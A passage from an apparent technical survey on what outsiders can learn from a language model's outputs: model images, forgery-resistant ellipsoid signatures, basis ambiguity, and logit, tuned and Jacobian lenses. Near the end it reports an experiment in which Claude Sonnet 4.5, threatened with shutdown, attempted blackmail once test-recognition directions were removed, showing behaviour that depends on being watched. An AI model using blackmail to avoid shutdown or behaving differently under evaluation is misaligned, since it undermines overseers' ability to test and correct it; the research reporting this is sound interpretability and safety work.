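A change of basis doesn't affect the model image, because the columns of W and WG span the same subspace. An outsider can therefore use the image to check which model produced an output, without knowing G or the prompt. They find the weighted sum of a model's known outputs closest to the new output and measure the difference, called the residual.

Suppose a second toy model is identical to the first except that its row for C is (1, 1.1). For the state (2, 1), its logits are (2, 1, 3.1, 1). In the first model, C's logit always equals A's plus B's, so that model cannot have produced this output.

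Real models are even easier to distinguish because their images have far fewer dimensions than the output space. Pythia-70M's image, for example, has 512 dimensions in a space of about 50,000. Two unrelated subspaces of this size normally share only the zero vector.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an output from Pythia-70M at training step 120,000. They compared it with the images of other checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and of similar models. The output fitted only the image of its own checkpoint, with a clear residual even for the checkpoints immediately before and after it.

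The same idea can show what kind of change a provider has made. One common change is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it adds a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix. Another is a new hidden prompt, which is text the provider inserts before the user's. The third column below gives Finlayson and colleagues' interpretations, and the last column adds alternatives.

| Logits for the same prompt | Image | Proposed interpretation | Other possible causes |
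|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update | An update that affects only other prompts |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of some layers | Different hardware, or a new temperature |
| Different | Differs in a few dimensions | LoRA update | Another small change to W |
| Different | Different | Full fine-tuning | A different model, or a change to W alone |

The main limitation is that the image depends only on W, so a provider could retrain every other layer without changing the image. A LoRA update to the attention layers would look the same as a new hidden prompt. Changing the learned factors in the final normalisation to other nonzero values would also leave the image unchanged, but it would change the ellipsoid.

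Small differences in the logits are weak evidence of an update, because OpenAI's API sometimes returned different outputs for the same request. An outsider would need to repeat each request before and after the suspected change to measure how much the outputs normally vary.

Finlayson and colleagues proposed detecting a LoRA update to W by factoring the old and new outputs into suitable matrices, but left the algorithm for future work. The rank lemma offers a simpler check. If the update has rank r, the old and new images together span at most d + r dimensions. For a width d of 4,096 and an update of rank 16, the combined outputs have rank at most 4,112. After full fine-tuning, the rank could reach 8,192. Rounding errors could hide a very small update or make full fine-tuning look like a lower-rank change.

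If a provider's outputs fit the image of an open model, the provider is very probably using that model or one with the same output matrix. A mismatch is weaker evidence that it isn't, because slight fine-tuning is enough to cause one.

### A signature that is harder to forge

A dishonest provider could also fake a match. Anyone who has collected d linearly independent outputs from a model knows its image, and every weighted sum of these outputs passes the test. The provider could therefore run a cheaper model and adjust its outputs to lie in the image of a more expensive one.

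The ellipsoid provides a stricter test. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated this with outputs from Olmo 2 7B, an earlier checkpoint of Olmo 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They adjusted each model's outputs to fit the images of the others, so that the linear test could no longer distinguish the models. For each candidate model, they reversed the stretch and checked whether the result had the correct length. The true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even between the two Olmo checkpoints.

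They argue that this signature is hard to forge because every known method of producing new points on the ellipsoid requires fitting it first. They call it "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable because they cannot prove that no shortcut exists. The computing time for the fit grows only as a power of the width, which is a much weaker guarantee than cryptographic systems offer. For a small model such as babbage-002, the fit would take an estimated $1,000 or so in queries and a few years on one machine, which is not much protection.

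Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers could give their ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user claimed that a model had produced something harmful and the provider denied it, the third party could check the logprobs against the ellipsoid. The third party would have to be trustworthy because, as with a shared secret key, anyone who can check the signature can also forge it.

The check confirms each output separately, so someone could arrange genuine outputs from different prompts into a text that the model never produced. Finlayson and colleagues propose keeping a database of every output, or using another model to work out from the logprobs whether each output follows from the text before it. Neither helps if the user has only the text. The check also requires logprobs, which some providers no longer return.

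A provider can also erase the signature by changing the outputs or the final layer. A constant temperature only rescales the ellipsoid, so the check can allow for it. If the API returns fewer than d logprobs, the outputs fall inside a flattened copy of the ellipsoid instead of on its surface. An output outside this copy must still have come from another model, but an output inside it is much weaker evidence of a match than one on the surface of the full ellipsoid.

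### The barrier to deeper layers

Once an outsider has $WG$, they can compute $G^{-1}h$, the final hidden state in an unknown basis, for any prompt whose full logits they can obtain. It might seem possible to treat these states as outputs and repeat the method on the previous layer.

The method needs a linear map from a small space to a larger one, which W provides by turning d numbers into V logits. One layer down, there is no lower rank to find, because the hidden states already fill all d dimensions and the MLP's inner vector is usually wider than the residual stream. The MLP also applies a nonlinear function between its matrices. The residual stream contains the sum of what every layer has added, and the final normalisation removes its overall length.

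Earlier researchers had recovered all the weights of some small networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such networks are linear except at certain boundaries, and an attacker can locate these by making tiny changes to the input and watching the output. A language model takes whole tokens as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues also listed these obstacles: attention, normalisation, other nonlinear functions, the size of the models and the limited precision of their outputs.

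More recent work has revealed more about the model, but not the weights of deeper layers. The ellipsoid method of Finlayson and colleagues provides further information about the final normalisation and output matrix, while Ellis and colleagues estimate the number of layers from response times.

### Could quantised weights remove the ambiguity?

Carlini and colleagues suggest that an outsider might recover W itself if the provider stores it quantised to 4 or 8 bits per weight. Each weight can then take only a small set of values, and almost every change of basis would produce values outside that set.

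For example, all the entries of the toy matrix W are −1, 0 or 1. Only eight of the infinitely many matrices WG have this property: W itself and the versions of it with columns swapped, signs of columns reversed, or both. The matrix WG in the earlier example contains a 2 and a 3, so an outsider who knew the allowed values could rule it out.

Swapping columns always preserves the allowed values if every column uses the same set, so more than one matrix would fit, contrary to what Carlini and colleagues say. This ambiguity is harmless because it only changes the order of the model's internal coordinates.

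Finding the right matrix is much harder at a realistic size. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, though particular cases may still be easy. Some encryption systems are based on similar problems. The learned factors in the final normalisation would make the search harder still, because they multiply each column by a different unknown amount.

The idea also requires the provider to quantise the output matrix, which may be uncommon. Carlini and colleagues say that large commercial models typically store their weights in 4 or 8 bits, but Finlayson and colleagues say that the output matrix generally stays at higher precision. The entries of a 16-bit matrix also have a limited set of possible values, but these are much closer together, so small recovery errors could make the correct matrix impossible to identify.

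## What a recovered output matrix can and cannot tell an interpreter

An outsider interpreting a closed model has to work with $WG$ and the matching final states $G^{-1}h$, where $G$ is unknown. Some common analyses give the same results as they would with the true $W$ and $h$, but the results of others depend on $G$.

### Analyses that survive a change of basis

Let $w_i$ be token i's row of W, written as a column, and let $U\Sigma R^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of W. The outsider sees $G^\top w_i$ instead of $w_i$. The table shows how common quantities behave under a general G and under an orthogonal G. After a successful ellipsoid fit, only an orthogonal G remains unknown.

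| Quantity | Any invertible G | Orthogonal G | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits and token rankings | Same | Same | $(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$ |
| Linear probes on the final state | Same | Same | $(G^\top v)^\top(G^{-1}h) = v^\top h$ |
| Linear relations between token vectors | Same | Same | If $w_C = w_A + w_B$, then $G^\top w_C = G^\top w_A + G^\top w_B$ |
| Lengths and cosines of token vectors | Change | Same | $w_i^\top w_j$ becomes $w_i^\top GG^\top w_j$, and $GG^\top = I$ if G is orthogonal |
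| Singular values and left singular vectors of W | Change | Same | $WG = U\Sigma(G^\top R)^\top$, which is a valid decomposition if G is orthogonal |
| Single entries of a vector | Change | Change | Each new entry mixes the old ones |

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a state's entries, with weights $v$ chosen to predict some property of the text, such as its language. For every probe an insider could use, the outsider has an equivalent one with weights $G^\top v$. But training may not find that equivalent probe, because many training methods penalise large weights. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that such a penalty makes the result depend on the basis.

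Cosine similarity is a common measure of how closely related two tokens are. In the toy model, the vectors for A and B are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The G from the previous section turns them into (2, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71. It also changes the cosine of B and D from −0.71 to 0.

Even if G is orthogonal, an outsider with only logprobs can't recover these cosines, because logprobs give W with its average row subtracted. In the toy model, this subtraction turns A's and B's vectors into (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), which point in opposite directions. The differences between token vectors don't change, so the outsider can still compare those.

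People who have the weights face a milder version of this problem. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity describes a particular set of weights, rather than the function the model computes, if rewriting the weights can change it without changing the outputs. For example, doubling a learned factor in the final normalisation and halving the matching column of W changes the cosines but no logits, if the model doesn't also use W as its embedding matrix. Multiplying the learned factors into W before comparing tokens avoids this.

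Attention heads allow more freedom, because queries $W_Q x_i$ and keys $W_K x_j$ affect the output only through their dot products. Without rotary position encoding, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix Λ and the keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves those dot products unchanged. Rotary encoding reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding tokens based on the cosines between their keys. It could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function.

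### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on G. They argued that training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product, because it uses the token vectors only through the softmax probabilities.

They represent a concept such as male–female by the direction that the differences between paired tokens share, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. Their estimate of it is

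$$\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top K^{-1} v,$$

where K is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. A change of basis replaces u with $G^\top u$, v with $G^\top v$ and K with $G^\top K G$, which gives

$$(G^\top u)^\top (G^\top K G)^{-1}(G^\top v) = u^\top G\,G^{-1}K^{-1}G^{-\top}G^\top v = u^\top K^{-1}v.$$

Subtracting the average row doesn't affect the covariance or the differences between tokens, so an outsider can compute the causal cosine from logprobs. In the toy model, the directions from B to C and from A to C have an ordinary cosine of 0 under W and 0.71 under WG, but a causal cosine of 0.52 under both.

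The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Each concept has a single shared direction.
- There are d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the whole space.
- Separable concepts are uncorrelated across tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Learning that a random token is French, for instance, should reveal little about its gender.

Even then, d positive numbers remain free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 but say they have no principle for choosing the values.

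They tested the measure on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except thing–part, the differences between paired tokens aligned with the shared direction much better than the differences between random pairs did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but related ones, such as different verb forms, had larger inner products. They also added a male–female direction to the final state after the words "Long live the". This made "queen" the most likely next token and, at higher strengths, pushed "king" out of the top five.

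*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the near-perpendicular pairs are weak evidence. Multiplying by the inverse covariance evens out the spread of the token vectors, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, with cosines typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 at a width of 4,096. Using the methods of a follow-up paper on concept hierarchies, Golechha and colleagues found that words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect them to point the opposite way. Lists of unrelated words and an untrained output matrix gave similar patterns.

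One reader questioned this test because the mammal words in the original plots also helped define the animal direction, so the plots would have looked much the same for any set of categories. If so, we can learn little about the model from either the original plots or the test. The 2023 alignment results are more convincing because Park and colleagues tested each pair against a direction computed without it. The larger inner products between related concepts are also hard to explain by high dimension alone.

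Some independent evidence supports using the inverse covariance. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each vector as a combination of a few learned directions. Without this adjustment to the output matrix, the learned directions had no coherent meaning, judging by examples. An outsider could repeat the adjusted version, because adjusting WG gives the same vectors as adjusting W, apart from a rotation.

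Other work, including *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), still builds on the causal inner product. But its three inventors and a new co-author argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) that information geometry is the natural choice. That geometry compares states by how much their output distributions differ, so it doesn't depend on G either.

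### Recovering final states

The outsider finds the final state for a new prompt by solving $z = (WG)x$ for $x = G^{-1}h$, where z is the vector of logits. This requires only d logits whose token vectors are linearly independent. In the toy model, A's logit of 2 and B's logit of 1 give $2x_1 = 2$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, so x = (1, 0), which is the state (2, 1) in the new basis.

An outsider can train probes on these states, but the states contain no information that the logits lack. Since h is a linear function of z, any linear probe on the final state is also a weighted sum of logits. A probe that recognises French text, for example, combines the scores the model gives to thousands of possible next tokens.

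The same reasoning applies to two models of width d that give identical probabilities for every prompt. Let $\bar W$ and $\bar W'$ be their centred output matrices, both of rank d. Then $\bar W h = \bar W' h'$, so

$$h' = (\bar W'^\top \bar W')^{-1}\bar W'^\top \bar W\, h,$$

which is a fixed matrix times h. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a general result of this kind in 2021 and called it linear identifiability. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a later "all-or-none" theorem, which states that under certain conditions a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. If two pairs of tokens have parallel differences in WG, this is therefore not an accident of the basis. But these results require the probabilities to match exactly, so they don't cover separately trained models that merely make similar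 predictions.

The low dimension of the outputs also makes them easier to store and analyse. A linear map can compress a next-token distribution over 100,000 tokens to about 4,096 numbers without losing information. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) used this compression to recover hidden prompts from the probabilities at several generation steps. It recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, and in one case raised the rate from 17 to 60 per cent.

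### Tokens that can never come first

The output matrix can show that some tokens are never the model's top choice. Suppose a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors:

$$w_t = \sum_i c_i w_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 1.$$

Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is why A can never come first in the toy model.

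As Finlayson and colleagues point out, an outsider can find these tokens without knowing W, because multiplying by G doesn't change the weights $c_i$. In WG, A's vector (2, 0) is still midway between C's (3, 1) and D's (1, −1). Centring doesn't change the weights either, because they sum to one.

Finlayson and colleagues say the model can't output these tokens, which is true only at temperature 0. With ordinary sampling, the toy model in state (2, 1) produces A 22 per cent of the time. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez reported in 2022 that such tokens can exist in real models but are rare.

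### Singular vectors of the output matrix

The left singular vectors of W may show how a model groups its vocabulary. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, computed them for three open models. Each vector has one entry per token, and Miyashita listed the 20 tokens with the largest entries in each of the first 30.

| Model | Ratio of first to second singular value | Examples of token groups |
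|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.9 | Punctuation and common English words; capitalised terms such as VALID and REQUIRED; Chinese characters |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | English words spelled with the old long s; French plural adjectives; adverbs such as "inevitably" |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.9 | Korean characters; mixtures of unrelated languages and subjects |

Miyashita measured how closely the tokens in a group are related by averaging the cosines between their vectors. The mean was 0.14 for GPT-OSS, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma. A matrix of random numbers the size of Gemma's would score only about 0.01, so the groups didn't arise by chance. But Miyashita doesn't report the average cosine between random tokens from the same model. That comparison is needed because the large first singular values suggest that many token vectors share a component, which would give even unrelated tokens a positive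 cosine.

The only control compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Gemma's groups barely changed, while some of Qwen's punctuation groups became groups of words from several languages. Miyashita also reports that some groups in both versions of Qwen contain vocabulary unfit to publish. The paper doesn't list this vocabulary, so readers can't judge the claim without requesting the data.

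Miyashita takes the long-s words as evidence that Gemma's training data included a large amount of text from before the nineteenth century, but their rarity could explain the pattern just as well. Training lowers the logits of rarely used tokens by pushing their vectors away from the model's typical final states, so those vectors can end up close together. Miyashita gives a similar explanation for a group of apparently unused tokens in Qwen. The lists also omit the tokens with the most negative entries, which matter just as much because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

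Miyashita also used the decomposition to look for glitch tokens, which make a model behave erratically, usually because they were rare in its training data. The score for token t is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,|U_{tk}|,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the k-th singular value. Each term is the absolute value of one coordinate of the token's vector, so the score mostly measures the vector's length. A low score marked between 2.2 and 4.9 per cent of each vocabulary as suspicious. In GPT-OSS, the tokens with very low scores included Chinese lottery spam and a well-known glitch token. Miyashita didn't test the score against labelled lists of glitch tokens, so its error rate is unknown.

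For now, this kind of analysis is practical only on open models. An outsider would have to recover W up to a rotation, which requires fitting an ellipsoid, and at Qwen's width of 1,536 the fit was estimated to take four years. The singular values of collected logits can't be used instead, because they also depend on the prompts. Adjusting by the inverse covariance doesn't help, because it makes all the singular values equal.

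### From outputs to circuits

None of these methods can identify a circuit, the set of components that carries out a particular computation. Outputs don't include intermediate states, attention weights or MLP weights, and models with different components can produce identical outputs. For example, adding a layer whose heads and MLP always output zero makes the model deeper without changing its logits.

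Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by changing or removing some of its components and measuring the effect on the output. This requires open weights or internal access from the provider. An outsider can only change the prompt, which may show what information the model uses but not which heads or MLPs process it.

An outsider who knows a model's configuration can look for an open model with a similar width, depth and type of normalisation, and study that instead. Depth matters because the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out for each token. But configuration estimates can be unreliable. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token, because most known models of width 4,096 are about that size. They acknowledged that width alone couldn't determine the parameter count, and their own measurement fits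 a width of 4,608 better.

Even a perfect match in configuration is little evidence about circuits. Every checkpoint of a Pythia model has the same configuration, including the one saved before training, when the model had not learned any circuits. Models with the same configuration can also learn different internal structures if their training data or random starting weights differ. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should show that a geometric pattern is stable across training runs before they generalise from it, and the same standard makes sense for circuits.

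A shared model image is much better evidence, although the provider may still have retrained the other layers.

Without such a match, a circuit found in the open model is only a hypothesis about the closed one. The outsider can test this hypothesis against the closed model's behaviour. For example, if the open model's circuit fails when a name appears twice in the prompt, the closed model should make the same mistake. A shared mistake makes the hypothesis more plausible, although a different circuit could cause the same error. If the closed model doesn't make the mistake, it probably doesn't use that circuit in the same way.

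## Reading intermediate layers through the output matrix

An outsider sees only a model's final output, but someone with the weights can apply the output matrix W to the residual stream after any layer. This technique, called the logit lens, comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist's blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2.

### The logit lens

Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The logit lens computes

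$$\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(x_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation. After the last layer, this is the model's actual output. After an earlier layer, it is what the model would output if it skipped all the remaining layers.

Suppose the toy model reaches its final state (2, 1) in steps. The embedding is (1, 0), the attention block adds (0, 2), and the MLP adds (1, −1). The model has no normalisation, so the lens just multiplies each state by W.

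| Stage | State | Logits for A, B, C, D | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| After embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0.30, 0.11, 0.30, 0.30 |
| After attention | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) | 0.09, 0.24, 0.66, 0.01 |
| After the MLP | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) | 0.22, 0.08, 0.61, 0.08 |

A, C and D start tied. After attention, C ranks first and B second. The MLP keeps C first but moves A into second place.

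On the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the first few layers gave either nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, early layers favoured "enormous" and "massive". By the middle layers, the token the model eventually output usually ranked near the top.

One exception was a prompt that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to the last word. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens showed this only in the last layers. The model must have carried some information about the word until then, in a form that the lens did not reveal.

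The input token also seemed to disappear from the readings after the first layer. But in an addition to the post, nostalgebraist noted that it often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens, well above most of the vocabulary.

### Why it works on some layers and fails on others

Nostalgebraist gives two reasons why the lens works. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

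Neither reason guarantees that early layers use the same directions as the last one. Suppose an early state in the toy model is (−1, 2), and later layers rotate every state a quarter turn clockwise, which makes this one (2, 1). Applying the lens to the early state gives the logits (−1, 2, 1, −3), which rank B first, while the model's final logits rank C first. The early state already determines the answer, but it is in the wrong coordinates for W. This resembles the unknown change of basis that an outsider faces, except that here the basis can differ from layer to layer.

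Training does not fit W to intermediate states, because W receives only final states during training. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two open model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They call the gradual change of coordinates across layers representational drift, and argue that it makes readings hard to interpret even on models where the lens appears to work.

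### Errors in normalisation

Mishandling the final normalisation can give a wrong reading even when the coordinates are right. Leaving out RMSNorm's division changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens, while leaving out its learned factors can also change the order.

Adding an RMSNorm with learned factors 1 and 3 to the toy model illustrates this. Dividing the state (2, 1) by its root mean square, 1.58, gives (1.26, 0.63), and multiplying by the factors gives (1.26, 1.90). The logits are then (1.26, 1.90, 3.16, −0.63), with B second. Without the RMSNorm, A would be second.

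Google's Gemma 2 models introduce another source of error. They store each factor as a number w and multiply by 1 + w. The toy factors would be stored as 0 and 2. Multiplying by those numbers without adding 1 gives the state (0, 1.26), and B and C tie for first place.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, ran into these problems with Gemma 2 27B. The study computed a vector for each of 171 emotions by averaging the model's state over stories about that emotion and subtracting the average over all the emotions. Multiplying the guilt vector from layer 31 by W put "guilt" among the top five tokens. Applying the final normalisation first removed "guilt" from the top five and filled the list for sadness with word fragments. The list for anger stayed clear, and the one for calm arguably improved.

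Hollowell explains that some learned factors are as high as about 82. A full state has enough variation in its other entries to limit the effect of these factors, but a difference between two averages does not. Hollowell therefore recommends normalising full states and multiplying difference vectors directly by W.

A cleaner list of words does not prove that the direct reading is right, however. If someone adds a small vector v to the final stream x, the logits change by approximately

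$$\frac{1}{r}\,W D\left(v - \frac{x\cdot v}{d\,r^2}\,x\right),$$

where r is the root mean square of x and D is the diagonal matrix of learned factors. The model applies the factors to v as well, so leaving them out misstates the effect of v on the logits. For the vectors from layer 31, neither reading is exact, because 14 more layers act on the stream before it reaches W. (Hollowell numbers the 46 layers from 0 to 45.)

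Hollowell notes that TransformerLens, a widely used library, merges the learned factors into W by default when it loads a model, so a multiplication that looks unnormalised already includes them. Nostalgebraist's original plots applied the normalisation but left out the learned factors. Two published readings of the same layer can therefore differ only because they handle these factors differently.

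Hollowell also used the normalised lens to measure how highly each emotion's own word ranked among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. The median rank improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23. The similarities between the emotion vectors, which don't depend on W, also changed fastest around layer 22, so the jump in the readings probably reflects a real change in the model. But the information first appears before layer 23, since the earlier ranks were already far better than the 128,000 expected by chance.

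### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for drift by training a separate map for each layer. Their tuned lens computes

$$\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)\big),$$

where $A_\ell$ is a d × d matrix and $b_\ell$ is a vector. The model's own weights stay fixed. At a width of 4,096, each layer's map has about 16.8 million numbers to learn.

Training adjusts the map to bring the reading q as close as possible to the model's final output p, averaged over many texts. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

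$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions match. In the toy table, the divergence from the final output is 0.248 after the embedding and 0.233 after attention. Attention barely reduces it, even though it puts the right token first, because it makes D much too unlikely. In the rotation example, a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns (−1, 2) into (2, 1), which brings the divergence to zero.

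On models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more predictive, more reliable and less biased than the logit lens. In one example on GPT-Neo 2.7B, the tuned lens produced interpretable output before layer 21, but the logit lens did not. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, similarly reports that on a transformer with units designed to be easier to interpret, a tuned lens revealed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the logit lens did.

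But the training objective rewards the map for predicting the output, whether or not the model uses the same information to produce it. Suppose the toy model's later layers replace the second coordinate of an early state with a value copied from an earlier token. If the old and new values usually agree, the trained map will rely on the old one and predict the output well. Changing the old value would then change the reading but not the output.

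Changing the intermediate state and running the remaining layers tests whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. If it does, a change that affects the lens's reading should affect the model's output in a similar way. Belrose and colleagues concluded from causal experiments that the tuned lens uses features similar to the model's own. This supports the method in general, though an individual reading can still be misleading.

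### How predictions change with depth

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four open models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave each model passages from Wikipedia and recorded the top token after every layer.

Very common tokens dominated the early readings. In Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia ranked first in more than 75 per cent of readings taken just after the first layer, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80 per cent of these early top-ranked tokens. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine using the context.

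The tuned lens could produce much of this pattern by itself. If an early state held no information about the next token, training would favour a lens that ignored the state and always gave roughly the model's average output, so its top token would always be a very common one. Gupta and colleagues report that their ablations of the tuned lens confirm that the readings reflect information in the early layers. Even so, a state that gives no basis for predicting anything better than a common token differs from one in which the model is actively promoting that token.

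The results on multiple-choice questions have stronger support. When the model had to answer A, B, C or D, the tuned lens showed these four letters reaching the top ranks in about the first half of the layers. Their order kept changing after that.

To test this without the lens, the researchers used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. They took the state from a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter after a patch in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in a later one.

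The output had to switch at some depth, because the state after the last layer fully determines the next token. The depth of the switch is more informative, because it was close to the layer where the tuned lens showed the valid options taking over the top ranks. This supports the lens's timing for these tasks but doesn't test the claim about common tokens.

Gupta and colleagues also found that function words and punctuation reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. When a factual answer had several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token appeared in a much later layer than the others. This is plausible because "New" is already in the model's input when it predicts "York".

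### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compute the correction between layers from the model's derivatives instead of training it to match the output (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They tested the method mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their Jacobian lens starts from a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect, and the researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

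$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The reading is then

$$\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the rotation example, $J_\ell$ is the rotation, so the reading is correct. In the erased-coordinate example, the column of $J_\ell$ for that coordinate is zero, so the coordinate, which the model discards, does not affect the reading.

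Because the average includes later positions, the top tokens are those that the state tends to make the model produce now or later, whereas the logit lens and the tuned lens cover only the next token. Averaging can also hide a direction's effect. If the direction raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect on that token is zero.

The Jacobian and logit lenses agree closely in the last several layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens yields interpretable tokens where the logit lens does not, although both produce mostly noise in about the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens quite useful, though somewhat less reliable than the Jacobian lens. They found the tuned lens the least useful of the three for prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, because it tends to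 show the answer instead of that step.

One of these prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking in that order. A patching experiment confirmed that these depths mattered to the computation.

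### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one for another inside the stream. Each token has a vector at layer ℓ, which is its row of $WJ_\ell$. With the vectors of two tokens as the columns of a matrix M, the swap is

$$c = M^{+}x, \qquad x' = x + M(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Here $M^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of M. It uses least squares to find c, the amounts of the two vectors in x, and σ exchanges those amounts. In the toy model with $J_\ell$ as the identity, the vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the swap turns the state (2, 1) into (1, 2), and B then ranks above A. In a real model, the swap leaves the part of x perpendicular to both vectors unchanged.

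Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that each needed one unstated intermediate fact, swaps like this moved the matching new answer to first place in 70 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might already partly encode "8", in which case the swap would replace the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent. This suggests the model uses the concept to compute the answer.

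They also compared the lens vectors with probe vectors, which they calculated without the lens. The probe vector for each concept came from averaging states over prompts that implied that concept. They split each probe vector into a part made of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the probe vector's variance. The table gives the results for 90 prompts.

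| What the researchers swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two tokens | 60% |
| Lens part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

A small part of the state therefore has most of the effect in these tests. This is partly because the lens selects directions for their average effect on the output. But it selects the "spider" direction for its effect on the token "spider", which does not explain why the number of legs in the output changes.

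Other computations don't depend on these directions. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed questions about a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width even though the lens showed no character count. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the count. So an empty reading is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

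The interventions can also reveal behaviour that the model does not usually show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario that gave it email access and threatened it with shutdown. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar tokens, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent), and the share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Recognising the test had therefore prevented some blackmail attempts.

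The lens can identify a concept only if a single token expresses it. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps worked poorly for small numbers, perhaps because the lens vectors don't match the directions the model uses to represent those numbers.

### Do multilingual models pass through English?

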